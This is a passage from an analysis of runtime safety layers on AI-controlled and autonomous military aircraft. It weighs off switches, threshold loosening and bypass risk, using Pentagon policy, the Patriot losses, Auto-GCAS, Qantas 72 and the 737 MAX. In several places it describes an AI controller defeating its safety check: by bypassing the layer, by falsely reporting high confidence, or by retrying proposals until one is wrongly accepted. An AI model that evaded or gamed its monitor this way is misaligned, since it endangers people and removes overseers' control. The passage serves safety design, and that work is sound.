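The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires designers to build autonomous weapons that complete an engagement within the time and area their commander intended. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or request operator input before continuing. This comes close to requiring a runtime safety layer but does not specify the design. The directive also calls for clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate a system's functions.

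The weapons exempt from the senior review described earlier include supervised systems that defend a base or a crewed ship or vehicle against sudden or overwhelming attacks, as long as they do not select people as targets. A Patriot battery that protects a headquarters from ballistic missiles would probably qualify. The exemption makes sense because these attacks leave the least time for human approval, but the losses of 2003 involved a weapon used in a very similar role.

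For other weapons, an urgent-need waiver can set aside the senior review but not the legal review. This removes one chance for somebody outside the programme to ask whether the weapon's safety features work, though it doesn't change any of the weapon's settings. The notices Congress requires go to its defence committees, so the public might never hear of a particular waiver.

Three later decisions by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave speed higher priority. In May 2025 he ordered cuts to the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees realistic testing of major weapons and reports to Congress. The order called for reducing its staff from 94 to 46 and ending its contractor support. Hegseth's memorandum cited an internal review that found redundant and non-essential work, and projected savings of more than $300 million a year.

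Fewer independent testers will probably mean fewer chances to discover before fielding that a safety layer intervenes too often. Squadrons would then discover it during use, when they could turn the layer off. The armed services still run their own tests, but testing helps only if somebody acts on the results. Testers had found Patriot's misclassification problem years before the system shot down the Tornado.

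In July 2025 Hegseth signed *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance*, a memorandum that withdrew restrictions on buying and using small drones. It gave field commanders more authority and told the services to treat the smallest drones as consumables, more like ammunition than aircraft. Hegseth wrote that lethality would not be hindered by "self-imposed restrictions".

This argument is partly sound for a cheap drone, because a layer that prevents crashes is worth less when a crash costs a few thousand dollars and nobody is on board. It is much weaker for a layer that keeps an armed drone away from friendly troops, because the drone's price does not affect the harm it could do. The memorandum mostly covers purchasing, training and approvals, and does not specify which onboard protections units may remove.

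The Pentagon's artificial intelligence strategy of January 2026 directs officials to remove obstacles to fielding AI, including delays in testing and certification. It provides for a board that can waive requirements not set by law, and it instructs the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

The claim that delay is the greater risk is hard to defend as a general rule, because it depends on the weapon, the enemy and the fault that testers might have found, and the strategy doesn't quantify any of them. The harm from a delay differs greatly between a logistics tool and an interceptor. Directive 3000.09 is department policy rather than a statute, so the new board might in principle have authority over some of its requirements.

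These documents all concern what officials may do. They make it easier to field a weapon with less review or testing, and ambitious officers can see from them which kind of mistake their superiors will forgive. They are not evidence that anyone has waived a requirement for a particular runtime safety layer, and none contains an order for a unit to switch one off.

### Lowering a threshold to find more targets

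The clearest published account of wartime demand moving a numerical threshold comes from Israel. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call on a system called Lavender. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told him that it gave most residents of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that officers treated people above a certain score as potential targets.

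According to these sources, the number of targets depended on where officers set the threshold, and superiors kept demanding more targets. When officers defined a militant more broadly, the system began to pick out police and civil-defence workers. The sources said its error rate was about 10 per cent even by the military's own check.

The Israeli military denied using an artificial intelligence system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and described its databases as tools that help analysts. The officers' accounts are detailed and broadly consistent with one another, but outsiders have not been able to examine the system or its settings.

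If the account of Lavender is accurate, officers changed its threshold because they needed more output, without new evidence that errors had become rarer or less harmful. A commander who needs more completed sorties could treat a safety layer's threshold the same way. Lavender was not itself a runtime safety layer, however. As described, it selected targets and did not monitor a weapon or override a controller, so changing its threshold did not disable any protection on an aircraft.

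An officer who loosens either threshold would also see the benefit before the harm. Lowering the bar for targets immediately produces a longer list, which superiors had asked for, while the people wrongly chosen have no way to report the error. Loosening the threshold of a collision-avoidance layer immediately lets more sorties continue without interruption, while the extra crash may come years later.

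### No public case on an AI weapon

There is no public record of anyone disabling a runtime assurance layer on an AI-controlled weapon in combat. The nearest documented case from the US armed forces is the Patriot missile system, where a human operator was the check on software that followed fixed rules.

The absence of known cases is weak evidence that no one has disabled such a layer. Few weapons are known to combine a learned controller with a separate runtime layer, so there have been few opportunities to disable one. Armed forces rarely publish the settings of weapons in use, and the most detailed official study of Patriot is still secret two decades later. An investigator would also need the weapon's own records to tell a disabled layer from one that failed, and a drone that crashes behind enemy lines may leave none.

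The pressure to disable safety layers is well documented, but that doesn't mean disabled layers are common and hidden. Pilots and commanders have also kept safety equipment they found useful, as the early record of Auto-GCAS suggests.

### The commander's case

A commander who wants to bypass a safety layer may be careful and well informed. The layer's designers know about the vehicle, its limits and perhaps the terrain, but not that forty soldiers are waiting for the aircraft to arrive. Any trade-off the layer makes between a crash and an interruption depends on how harmful its designers judged each to be in advance, and a commander may know that an interruption today would be far more harmful than they assumed.

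Suppose, for illustration, that an uncrewed aircraft jams enemy radars so that crewed bombers can pass. Over 1,000 sorties, its safety layer prevents five crashes but wrongly breaks off 20 missions. If each broken-off mission carries a 5 per cent chance that the enemy shoots down a bomber, the layer saves five drones but leads, on average, to the loss of one bomber and its crew. Most people would switch it off, because a commander who left it on to comply with a peacetime rule would be sacrificing aircrew to save drones.

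Closer human supervision can be just as harmful when attacks come quickly. Hawley criticizes Patriot's automatic mode but accepts that it is necessary against a large salvo of ballistic missiles. Operators who trust the system too little and insist on examining each target could be overwhelmed. The Air Force's restrictions of April 2003 did no harm only because Iraq fired no more missiles.

Delays in fielding can also kill people. On 25 February 1991, a Scud hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery that should have engaged it had been running for over 100 hours, and a growing timing error made it look for the missile in the wrong part of the sky. The Army already knew about the error and had written corrected software, but the software did not reach Dhahran until the day after the attack, according to the General Accounting Office, the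 congressional watchdog that investigated.

Approving or delivering that software two days sooner might have saved the soldiers. This is a strong argument for speed, and people who write safety rules should take it seriously. But the incident also shows the danger of wartime improvisation. According to the *Software System Safety Engineering Handbook*, engineers had designed and tested the system for no more than 24 hours of continuous operation. Crews kept it running because they expected attacks at any time, and nobody had told them clearly how long was too long. Restarting it would have cleared the error.

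A commander's case for loosening or bypassing a safety layer is most convincing for a single mission with a known threat. It is weaker for a standing order, because commanders, like squadron pilots, see far more missions spoiled by the layer than crashes it prevented, and so may overestimate the harm it does.

It also matters who bears the risk. Pilots who turn off their own collision avoidance endanger mainly themselves. The Department of Defense safety guide reproduces an FAA definition of acceptable risk that also treats the user as the person at risk, with officials accepting a risk knowing that "it is the user who is exposed". In the Patriot losses, the users were on the ground and survived. The three people who died belonged to another service or another country's air force and had no say in which mode the batteries were in.

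The same applies to the jamming drone. If its safety layer only keeps it from hitting the ground, a commander who switches the layer off risks only the drone. If the layer also keeps it clear of the bombers, one collision would cancel the gains from completing the 20 missions. Before accepting the commander's case, somebody has to establish which of these limits the switch removes, and a switch that disables the whole layer removes both.

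## What remains of a guarantee when the layer is widened or switched off

A commander who wants to loosen a safety layer needs to know how much protection will be left. That depends on what the layer guaranteed before the change, and no layer guarantees safety in all circumstances.

### A guarantee with conditions

A safety layer guarantees that a vehicle stays in the safe set if the vehicle starts there, the layer is on, the sensors work, and the layer's assumptions about the vehicle and its surroundings hold. If any of these conditions fails, the vehicle may still be safe because the pilot is careful or the ground is far away, but the guarantee no longer applies.

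Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, give a mathematical version for layers that check an AI controller's commands. They prove that the probability of breaking a safety limit during a mission is at most

Γ + ε + η,

where Γ is the chance that the vehicle's true state ever falls outside the range estimated from its sensors, ε is the chance of an error in the check itself, summed over the mission, and η is the risk left over in the design of the backup. Nothing in the sum describes the controller, so the bound holds even for a controller that is trying to cause a crash. But the proof requires a "no bypass" rule, under which the controller can reach the engine and control surfaces only through the layer.

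Suppose Γ and η are each one in a million and the check never errs. The risk is then at most two in a million, whatever the controller does. If the layer can be bypassed, the risk also depends on the controller, which nobody has verified. Suppose the controller bypasses the layer on 1 per cent of missions and would issue an unsafe command on one mission in ten. Under Wan and colleagues' rule, the risk is then at least 0.01 × 0.1, or one in 1,000, which is 500 times the earlier bound. Strictly, this is the chance of carrying out an unsafe command, and Wan and colleagues note that a command can fail the check without leading to an accident.

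A rule can bypass the safety layer just as a switch can. Wan and colleagues give the example of a rule that skips the check whenever the controller reports high confidence. A bad controller could report high confidence every time, and the check would never run.

The ways of weakening a layer affect different conditions:

| Change to the layer | Condition that fails | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller buffers, or a threshold widened within the spare margin | None, if errors stay within the smaller buffer | The guarantee, under stricter assumptions |
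| Threshold widened past the edge of the safe set | The backup can still rescue the vehicle when it takes over | No guarantee for that limit |
| Inhibited in some conditions | The layer is on | The guarantee in other conditions, if the vehicle is in the safe set when they begin |
| Switched off, or never fitted | The layer is on | The primary controller alone |

Switching a layer back on does not always restore the guarantee, because the vehicle may have left the safe set while the layer was off. The truck in the earlier example needs 25 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If the driver turns the layer on at that speed 20 metres from the wall, the layer brakes at once, but the truck still hits the wall at about 32 km/h. A pilot who turns Auto-GCAS back on near the bottom of an attack dive could likewise be too low for it to prevent a crash.

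### Thin margins and void ones

The pull-up in the worked Auto-GCAS dive used 213 metres of height. If the terrain map puts the ground 100 metres too low, a layer with a 150-metre buffer starts the pull-up at an apparent height of 363 metres and a true height of 263 metres, so the aircraft clears the ground by 50 metres. With a 50-metre buffer and the same map error, the pull-up starts at a true height of 163 metres, and the aircraft hits the ground while still descending at about 62 metres per second.

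| Setting | Map correct | Map 100 m too low |
|---|---|---|
| 150 m buffer | Clears by 150 m | Clears by 50 m |
| 50 m buffer | Clears by 50 m | Hits the ground |
| Pull-up at 200 m, below the height needed | Hits the ground | Hits the ground |

Cutting the buffer from 150 metres to 50 limits the guarantee to height errors of up to 50 metres. Starting the pull-up at 200 metres voids the guarantee, because the aircraft needs 213 metres even with perfect data.

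The risk from a thinner margin depends on the size of the errors it has to allow for. If height errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 metres, the map will be more than 50 metres too low in about 0.6 per cent of recoveries. If the standard deviation is 50 metres, that figure rises to about 16 per cent. A setting that is reasonable over well-surveyed ground may therefore be reckless over badly mapped mountains.

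When the data are very poor, no setting works well. Wan and colleagues prove a limit that applies to any rule for accepting or rejecting commands. Suppose jamming makes a safe pass over a ridge look so much like a fatal one that no test of the data can answer "safe" more than 20 percentage points more often for the safe pass. A layer that allows 90 per cent of the safe passes must then also allow at least 70 per cent of the fatal ones. Changing the threshold cannot solve this problem, but the pilot can avoid it by flying high enough to clear the ridge in either case.

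### Why it matters when the layer is off

The residual risk is the probability per sortie that danger arises and the layer does not prevent the crash:

residual risk = h × (1 − e × a).

Here h is the probability of danger on a sortie, e is the layer's effectiveness (the share of dangers it averts when it is on and working), and a is its availability on demand. The formula assumes that nothing else would avert the crash. The table uses an h of one in 100,000 and an e of 98 per cent.

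| Use of the layer | Availability on demand | Crashes in 10 million sorties | Compared with always on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always on | 100% | 2 | 1 |
| Off at random in 5% of sorties | 95% | 6.9 | About 3.5 times |
| Off in the 5% of sorties that carry 40% of the danger | 60% | 41 | About 21 times |
| Always off | 0% | 100 | 50 times |

The layer is off equally often in the second and third rows, but the results differ because availability on demand is the share of dangers that arise while the layer is on. That share can be much lower than the share of sorties flown with it on. A squadron that logged only how often its pilots used the switch would record 95 per cent in both cases.

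If 5 per cent of sorties carry 40 per cent of the danger, danger must be about 13 times as common on those sorties as on the rest. Combat can easily produce such a difference. Pilots attacking ground targets often fly low and fast, at night, with their attention on the target and on enemy fire, so they are more likely to hit the ground. They also get more nuisance activations when flying low, so they often most want the layer off on the sorties where they most need it. The earlier example of combat thresholds assumed that danger is ten times as common at low level. If pilots switched the layer off only at low level, on 5 per cent of all sorties, those sorties would carry about 34 per cent of the danger, and the residual risk would be about 18 times as high as with the layer always on.

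Raising the layer's effectiveness from 98 to 99 per cent would prevent fewer than one of such a squadron's 41 crashes. Persuading pilots to keep it on in half of the dangerous situations where it is now off would prevent about 20.

A layer's protection is its effectiveness multiplied by its availability, so a weaker layer that stays on can save more aircraft than a stronger one that pilots turn off. An always-on layer that averts 90 per cent of dangers would leave 10 crashes in 10 million sorties. The 98 per cent layer does better only if its availability on demand is above about 92 per cent. This supports the decision to rank collision avoidance last among the requirements for Auto-GCAS. Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot in the Auto-GCAS research expected that a single false pull-up would be enough for pilots to turn the system off.

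A thinner margin reduces the layer's effectiveness instead of its availability. If every danger resembled the worked dive and height errors had a standard deviation of 20 metres, the 50-metre buffer would lower effectiveness from 98 to about 97 per cent and raise the residual risk by about 30 per cent. With a standard deviation of 50 metres, effectiveness would fall to about 82 per cent and the residual risk would be about nine times as high.

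The formula counts only the danger that the layer guards against. Unlike the risk ratio described earlier, it leaves out aircraft lost because of a false activation, so a commander needs more than the formula to decide whether to switch the layer off.

### How chemical plants count time in bypass

Engineers at refineries and chemical plants already do a version of this calculation. Their safety standard, IEC 61511, covers automatic functions such as closing a valve when the pressure in a vessel gets too high. They rate each function by its probability of failure on demand, which corresponds to 1 − e × a in the formula above. The inverse of that probability is the risk reduction factor. The first of the standard's four safety integrity levels covers factors from 10 to 100, and the second requires a factor above 100.

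The first edition of the standard, IEC (2003), required engineers to calculate whether each function met its target and to include repair times. The 2016 edition requires plants to define the longest time a function may spend in bypass for repair or testing. Ed Marszal, a member of the standard's committee and head of the consultancy Kenexis, explains that a function in bypass for a test cannot act, so time in bypass adds to its probability of failure. If a plant keeps a function in bypass longer than its calculation assumed, it no longer has the protection it calculated.

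Suppose hidden faults give a pressure function a failure probability of 0.005, or a risk reduction factor of 200. The plant bypasses it for one 72-hour repair a year. Marszal says engineers settled on 72 hours so that a device that fails on Friday evening can wait for Monday's day shift. Those hours are 0.82 per cent of the year, so the total probability of failure rises to about 0.013 and the risk reduction factor falls to 76. This moves the function from the second level to the first. To stay in the second, the plant could bypass it for no more than about 44 hours a year.

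This result is a little less precise than it looks. *Using Time-at-Risk to Set Maximum Time That an IPL Can Be Bypassed* (Bridges, 2022) describes the failure probability of a protection layer as an order-of-magnitude estimate with a large uncertainty. But a plant can log its bypass hours exactly, so they may be the most reliable figure in the calculation.

Engineers also disagree about whether to add the hours so directly. Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues (2010), in *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems*, note that IEC 61508, the more general standard behind IEC 61511, has no separate formula for planned downtime during tests. Their own method keeps known downtime apart from hidden failures, because plants often take extra precautions when they know a function is off, or stop production altogether. The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 lets a plant keep running with a device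 in bypass only if a hazards analysis finds that such precautions are adequate, according to the text quoted by Elliott, in *A bypass by any name is risky. Time for a rethink?*

This is a sound reason for a plant that tests its valves during a shutdown, when little can go wrong, but not for a squadron that turns off its protection for an attack. Calculated the plant's way, the layer in the example has a risk reduction factor of 50 when always on and about 14 when off at random in 5 per cent of sorties. If those sorties account for 40 per cent of the danger, the factor falls to 2.4, which is too low for any rating.

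A plant's accounts could miss that last case, because a simple count of hours treats danger as equally likely in every hour. They can also miss human mistakes. In another episode of the Kenexis podcast, Marszal argues that engineers should keep human failures out of the calculation because it can predict only random equipment faults. The result would then leave out a bypass that somebody forgot to end, like the inhibited warnings in Alaska.

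### When the layer fails by itself

A safety layer can also become unavailable without anyone switching it off. On 6 May 2023, an F-16 took off from Osan Air Base in South Korea on the first day of an exercise simulating wartime flying. About 11 seconds later, as it entered cloud, a partial power failure disabled Auto-GCAS and corrupted the data behind the pilot's main attitude display, which shows whether the aircraft is level. According to the *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, the display was wrong but kept responding to the controls and gave no fault warning.

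The standby display disagreed with the main one, and the pilot could not work out which way the aircraft was pointing. He came out of the cloud too low to recover and ejected 710 feet above the ground, suffering minor injuries. The aircraft, worth $29.4 million, crashed in a field less than three minutes after take-off. The power failure had also disabled a related system that lets a disoriented pilot command the aircraft to return to level flight automatically, but this pilot did not try to use it.

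Investigators attributed the F-16 crash in South Korea to the instrument failure and the weather. They did not name the pilot or the loss of Auto-GCAS as a cause (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Electrical Issue, Poor Weather Led to Fiery F-16 Crash in S. Korea*, 2024). Auto-GCAS could not have worked safely with data from the failed instruments, and its requirements forbid a recovery when a supporting system has failed.

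The same aircraft had indicated an Auto-GCAS failure nine days earlier. Maintenance staff replaced the batteries in its navigation unit and found that everything worked, but the fault returned on the accident flight. The investigators saw no evidence that the repair was relevant, but they could not determine what caused the power failure, so a connection remains possible.

At Osan, a single fault endangered the pilot and removed the protection. Faults like this matter far more than random breakdowns. If the layer in the earlier example broke down at random on one sortie in 1,000, the residual risk would rise by only about 5 per cent. Suppose instead that a power fault strikes one sortie in a million, always disables the layer and endangers the aircraft half the time. This fault is 1,000 times rarer than the random breakdown, but it adds five crashes per 10 million sorties to the two that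 the layer would fail to prevent anyway.

### Losing the basis for approval

Switching off Auto-GCAS leaves a trained pilot with roughly the risk that pilots accepted before 2014, but the safety case for an AI controller may depend entirely on its runtime safety layer. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes runtime assurance as the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers, until engineers can prove how neural networks will behave. An official who approves a controller on this basis has approved it only in combination with the layer, and has no evidence that it is safe enough to fly with the layer off.

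Suppose an AI controller would get into danger on one sortie in 100, but with its safety layer on, only two sorties in 10 million end in a crash. That is the same crash rate as the pilot's in the earlier example, so the two would appear equally safe in a test with the layer on. The table shows what happens if the layer is off at random in 5 per cent of sorties.

| Primary controller | Danger per sortie | Crashes in 10 million sorties, layer always on | Crashes with the layer off in 5% of sorties |
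|---|---|---|---|
| Trained pilot | 1 in 100,000 | 2 | About 7 |
| AI controller | 1 in 100 | 2 | About 5,000 |

These figures are invented, and a good AI controller might be safer than the pilot. But evaluators cannot tell a good controller from a bad one by testing with the layer on.

Frequent controller updates add to the problem. The result by Wan and colleagues allows developers to retrain or replace a controller without a new safety argument, as long as they don't change the estimate of the vehicle's state, the check or the backup. But the controller on board may be only days old, and the record of earlier versions is little evidence of how it would fly without protection.

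An aircraft may still be acceptable to fly after the original justification is lost. Its developers may have tested the controller thoroughly in simulation without the safety layer, or the aircraft may be a cheap drone over empty sea. Somebody then has to make a new case from that evidence. A waiver can remove that requirement without making the controller any safer.

A trained pilot cannot fully replace a safety layer either. The pilot at Osan had about 124 hours in the F-16 and had practised for instruments that froze or failed, but never for ones that kept moving and gave wrong readings.

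### Habits and test results from the protected period

The comparison with the years before 2014 also assumes that pilots still fly as they did then. A few test pilots said that having Auto-GCAS would change how they flew, and new pilots may never have flown without it. Suppose, for illustration, that protection makes pilots get into danger twice as often, and that they then switch the layer off on the sorties that carry 40 per cent of the danger. They would have about 82 crashes in 10 million sorties, compared with 100 if the Air Force had never fitted the layer. On the unprotected sorties, they would crash twice as often as pilots who had never had the layer.

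A learned controller could develop the same habit. Hobbs and colleagues describe a practice called shielding, in which developers run the safety layer while the controller learns by trial and error. If the layer corrects every dangerous command, the controller may never learn to avoid giving them. It could then push against a limit on every flight without a crash to reveal the problem. Developers can check for this fairly easily by switching the layer off in simulation.

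Test results also depend on the settings used. A recovery that clears the ground when it starts late will normally do so when it starts earlier, but success with an early start doesn't show that a later start would work. Widening a threshold makes the layer activate later, so a squadron that does this loses much of its evidence that the layer prevents crashes. It keeps good evidence about nuisance activations, since a layer that rarely activated falsely before the change should do so even less afterward.

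The process industry has a rule for a similar problem. When a plant selects certain programmable devices because of their past record, the 2003 edition of IEC 61511 requires engineers to identify any difference between the old and new operating conditions and show by analysis and testing that it is unlikely to cause failures. Even a routine test may not match a real emergency. Hauge and colleagues describe a gas detector that technicians test by feeding gas through a special port. The detector can pass while dirt blocks the main openings through which it would sense a real leak.

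Changing the controller can invalidate a test too, even if nobody adjusts the layer. Wan and colleagues consider a check that wrongly accepts 5 per cent of unsafe commands. If the controller proposes one command and the layer takes over after a rejection, the error rate is 5 per cent. But many AI planners try again after a rejection. If every proposal is unsafe and the errors are independent, the chance that the check accepts one is 40 per cent after ten attempts and 92 per cent after fifty, which a test with one proposal per cycle would not reveal.

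## Rules and designs for switching a layer off

Pilots need a way to stop a safety layer that is endangering the aircraft, but an off switch also lets them remove protection they need. Auto-GCAS gives pilots both an off switch and a way to interrupt a single recovery.

One argument for the off switch is that pilots accept a system more readily if they can turn it off. The evidence for this is thin. Hobbs and colleagues report that the switch built trust, but they cite another study for the claim. Lyons and colleagues do not list the switch among the factors that shaped their test pilots' trust, although their list is only partial. A stronger argument comes from airliners whose automatic protections did harm.

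### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when one of its three air-data units began sending wrong values. Two minutes later, the flight control computers pushed the nose down. According to *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report summary, the command lasted less than two seconds but threw almost everyone not wearing a seatbelt against the ceiling. It injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew.

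The wrong values included angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, which shows how close the aircraft is to a stall. The computers compared readings from three independent units. If one of the two readings they normally used jumped away from the others, they used a stored earlier value for 1.2 seconds. But a second jump 1.2 seconds after the first could get past this check. This software flaw let bad data from one unit trigger a command to dive, despite the two other sources.

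The ATSB found that the captain pulled back at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. An off switch could not have prevented these injuries, because the command ended in about the time an alert pilot takes to react.

Less than three minutes later, the nose dropped again, though less sharply. The crew might have prevented this second drop by shutting down the faulty unit from an overhead panel. Instead, following the fault messages, they changed the source of the captain's attitude data and restarted one of the flight control computers. The second drop came shortly after that restart, according to the ATSB's interim report, *In-flight upset 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2009).

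Airbus supplied the missing procedure eight days after the accident, telling crews to switch off both parts of a unit with this fault. It revised the procedure in December to cover cases where the "off" lights failed to come on, and again in January 2009 after the fault occurred on another aircraft, according to the ATSB (2011). Airbus also redesigned the software to reject a unit's air data for the rest of the flight if the angle-of-attack readings were inconsistent. It planned to cancel the procedure once operators had installed the new software.

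Airbus kept the automatic protection. The flaw had caused only one known dive in over 28 million flight hours, so removing the protection from every A330 would probably have made flying more dangerous.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing added a function called MCAS to the 737 MAX so that the control column would feel heavy enough near a stall, as the rules require. MCAS moved a control surface by itself when a sensor showed a high angle of attack. Its false activations therefore raise the same question about what a crew should be able to disconnect, even though it was not strictly a runtime safety layer.

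The FAA (2020) explains in its review of the aircraft that a single faulty sensor could activate the original version of MCAS. MCAS then tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. If a pilot corrected this with the electric trim switches and let go, MCAS could push again five seconds later. The pushes added up until pulling on the control column could no longer hold the nose up. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

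Crews could stop MCAS with cut-out switches that disconnected the stabiliser's electric trim. According to Indonesian findings reproduced by AirInsight, the crew of an earlier Lion Air flight, LNI043, eventually used them and flew on, trimming with a hand wheel. PBS's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds* notes that the flight manual and training did not mention MCAS, so the crew had to work out the problem without knowing about the system.

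Nine days after the first crash, the FAA ordered crews to use a revised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. The Independent reported that the Ethiopian crew used the cut-out switches four months later but could not trim by hand because the aircraft was flying too fast. They restored power to try the electric trim, and MCAS forced the nose down again. The switches had disconnected both the faulty function and the easiest way to reverse its effects. An off switch for a safety layer should therefore disconnect only that layer.

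Boeing's redesign made the cut-out switches less important. MCAS now compares two sensors and ignores them if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It activates only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and it stops while the pilot can still control the aircraft with the column alone. The FAA required that safe flight after a stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly the crew carried out a procedure. Designers of military safety layers could adopt the same rule by limiting what a false activation can do before anyone switches the layer off.

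European and US regulators disagreed about how prominent an off control should be on the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft's "stick shaker" vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, but a bad sensor can set it off when there is no stall. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive* (2021) required coloured caps on the stick shaker's circuit breakers, which made the warning easier to silence. The FAA's directive did not require the caps. EASA explicitly allowed pilots to stop a false warning so that it would not distract them, according to Engineering News' *European Union aviation regulator has cleared Boeing 737 MAX to return* (2021).

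### Stopping one activation or disabling the layer

These accidents support giving pilots a way to stop an activation in progress, but they give much less support to letting pilots switch the layer off in advance and leave it off.

The layer from the earlier examples makes 10,000 false activations in 10 million sorties. If one in 1,000 of these would crash the aircraft when the pilot had no way to stop it, and a suitable control would let pilots prevent 90% of those crashes, the control would reduce the number of crashes from ten to one.

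| Pilot's control | Crashes caused by false activations | Crashes the layer does not prevent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Button that stops the current activation | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Off switch, used at random on 5% of sorties | 1 | 6.9 | About 8 |
| Off switch, used on the 5% of sorties that carry 40% of the danger | 1 | 41 | About 42 |

The button gives pilots the full benefit of the switch without lowering the layer's availability. But a disoriented pilot may mistake a correct recovery for a false one and stop it. The layer makes 98 correct recoveries in this example, so the button would do more harm than good if pilots wrongly stopped more than about 9 per cent of them.

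The button also does not suit every fault. A broken sensor may trigger the layer repeatedly, as it did with MCAS, and a crew that has identified the fault needs to be able to disconnect the layer for the rest of the flight. A pilot who expects a false pull-up to spoil an attack will want to prevent it, because by the time the pilot presses the button, the aircraft is no longer on target. A false pull-up is short, so most of the demand for an off switch will come before the activation, when the pilot is only guessing that it will happen.

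### What drivers do with an off switch

Cars provide some of the best evidence that people will use a convenient switch to silence a system that annoys them. In 2018 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers, reported on the settings of cars that owners had brought to dealers for service. Front-crash prevention systems were on in 93 per cent of the cars that had them, but systems that warn of or correct lane drifting were on in only 51 per cent.

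Observers recorded the actual settings, which the Auto-GCAS surveys did not do. Drivers seem to have kept front-crash prevention, which rarely interrupted them, and turned off lane systems, which reacted to many harmless movements. However, lane systems often have their own button, while the setting for front-crash prevention may be deep in a menu, so the figures cannot show whether drivers turned lane systems off because they were annoying or because they were easy to turn off.

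US regulators responded to this risk by restricting the off switch. A 2024 rule from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration requires automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks and bars manufacturers from fitting a control whose only purpose is to turn the braking off, except in law-enforcement vehicles. A control with another purpose, such as selecting low-range four-wheel drive, may still turn it off as a side effect. The rule as issued set a deadline of September 2029, and the carmakers' trade association challenged it in court in January 2025.

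The United Nations regulation on emergency braking, which applies in Europe, is less strict. It permits an off switch but requires at least two deliberate actions to use it, and the braking must come back on the next time the driver starts the car. Nobody will be able to compare crash rates under the two approaches for years.

A ban makes sense for a car because an ordinary driver almost never has a good reason to approach a wall at full speed. Fighter pilots fly toward the ground as part of their work, so the European approach suits them better.

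### Settings between on and off

Graded modes, such as the "norm" and "min" settings of Auto-GCAS, let a pilot remove a small annoyance without giving up all the protection. Engineers can analyze and test each mode in advance, so the pilot chooses among known risks.

Graded modes work technically, and squadrons have flown with them for years. It is less clear whether they keep pilots from using the off switch. Finding out would require comparing switch records from units with and without graded modes, and nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

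Pilots also have to know which mode the aircraft is in. The A330 has three levels of flight control. "Normal law" provides all the automatic protections, "alternate law" drops or changes some of them, and "direct law" provides none. The computers switch levels automatically after certain failures. The ATSB reports that after the second dive on Flight 72, the aircraft stayed in alternate law until it landed, but the crew thought it was in direct law because the automatic trim had stopped working. They also did not recall seeing the amber crosses that should have marked the change. Three experienced pilots misread a system with three levels, so a combat aircraft should probably have no more than two or three.

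Designers can also set a layer to be inhibited automatically in particular places or conditions. The Auto-GCAS requirements rule out a recovery during refuelling and landing. They also rule it out when the aircraft is too slow or its angle of attack is too high, because a pull-up could then stall it. The system must alert the pilot when low speed prevents a recovery.

Automatic inhibition reduces nuisance activations. In the light-aircraft study described earlier, suppressing the system near runways nearly halved them. But the study did not measure how many real dangers the suppression would hide, and the inhibited ring of airspace at Guam shows how far people can expand such an area. An inhibition defined by its purpose, such as "within this distance of the planned target while the aircraft is attacking", is harder to expand than one defined only by a line on a map.

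### Coming back on

The pilots in Alaska had good reasons to inhibit their warnings and then forgot to restore them. Suppose a pilot switches a layer off for a three-minute attack and on one sortie in ten forgets to switch it back on for another hour. The layer is then off for an average of nine minutes per sortie, six of them because of forgetting. A timer that restores the layer after five minutes would cut the average to 3.2 minutes.

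A timer can also restore the layer at a bad moment, such as during a second attack or when the aircraft is already too low for a recovery. The layer could instead keep calculating while it is off and turn back on once the aircraft has been well inside the safe set for, say, 30 seconds. A short tone beforehand would give the pilot a chance to extend the inhibition.

MCAS shows the danger of letting a layer resume automatically after a fault. Each time a pilot stopped trimming, it reset itself and acted again on the same bad data. Airbus chose the opposite for the A330, whose new software excludes a suspect unit until the end of the flight. The requirements for Auto-GCAS fall between the two, since the system leaves its failed state once the failure clears. That keeps availability high, but with an intermittent fault like the one at Osan, a layer could resume just before its data become wrong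 again.

The right rule depends on why the layer is off. If a pilot switched it off, it should come back on by itself, because the usual mistake is forgetting that it is off. If the system switched it off because of bad data, it should stay off until an independent source has confirmed that the data are good. Restoring a system at every start is proven in cars, but the more elaborate versions for combat aircraft are only proposals.

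### Showing the status and warning in advance

A crew cannot correct a setting it does not know about. On the original 737 MAX, a message was supposed to appear when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but it worked only if the airline had chosen an optional gauge. The FAA required Boeing to make the message work on every aircraft.

A status light is necessary but not sufficient, since the bright light in the Hageland aircraft became part of the normal view. A light that is on during most flights conveys very little. Designers could show the status to somebody who is not used to seeing it, such as a flight leader or a controller, or make the display change when the aircraft gets close to the ground. No published results support either idea for this kind of layer.

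Advance cues, such as the chevrons in the F-16, might also reduce the demand for an off switch, but nobody has published a measurement of that effect.

### What to record

Under the Auto-GCAS requirements, the system must record data about each automatic recovery. The published selection of requirements does not include one for recording when a pilot changes the mode or turns the system off. An air force that logged only activations would know how often the system interrupted its pilots, but not how often they flew without it.

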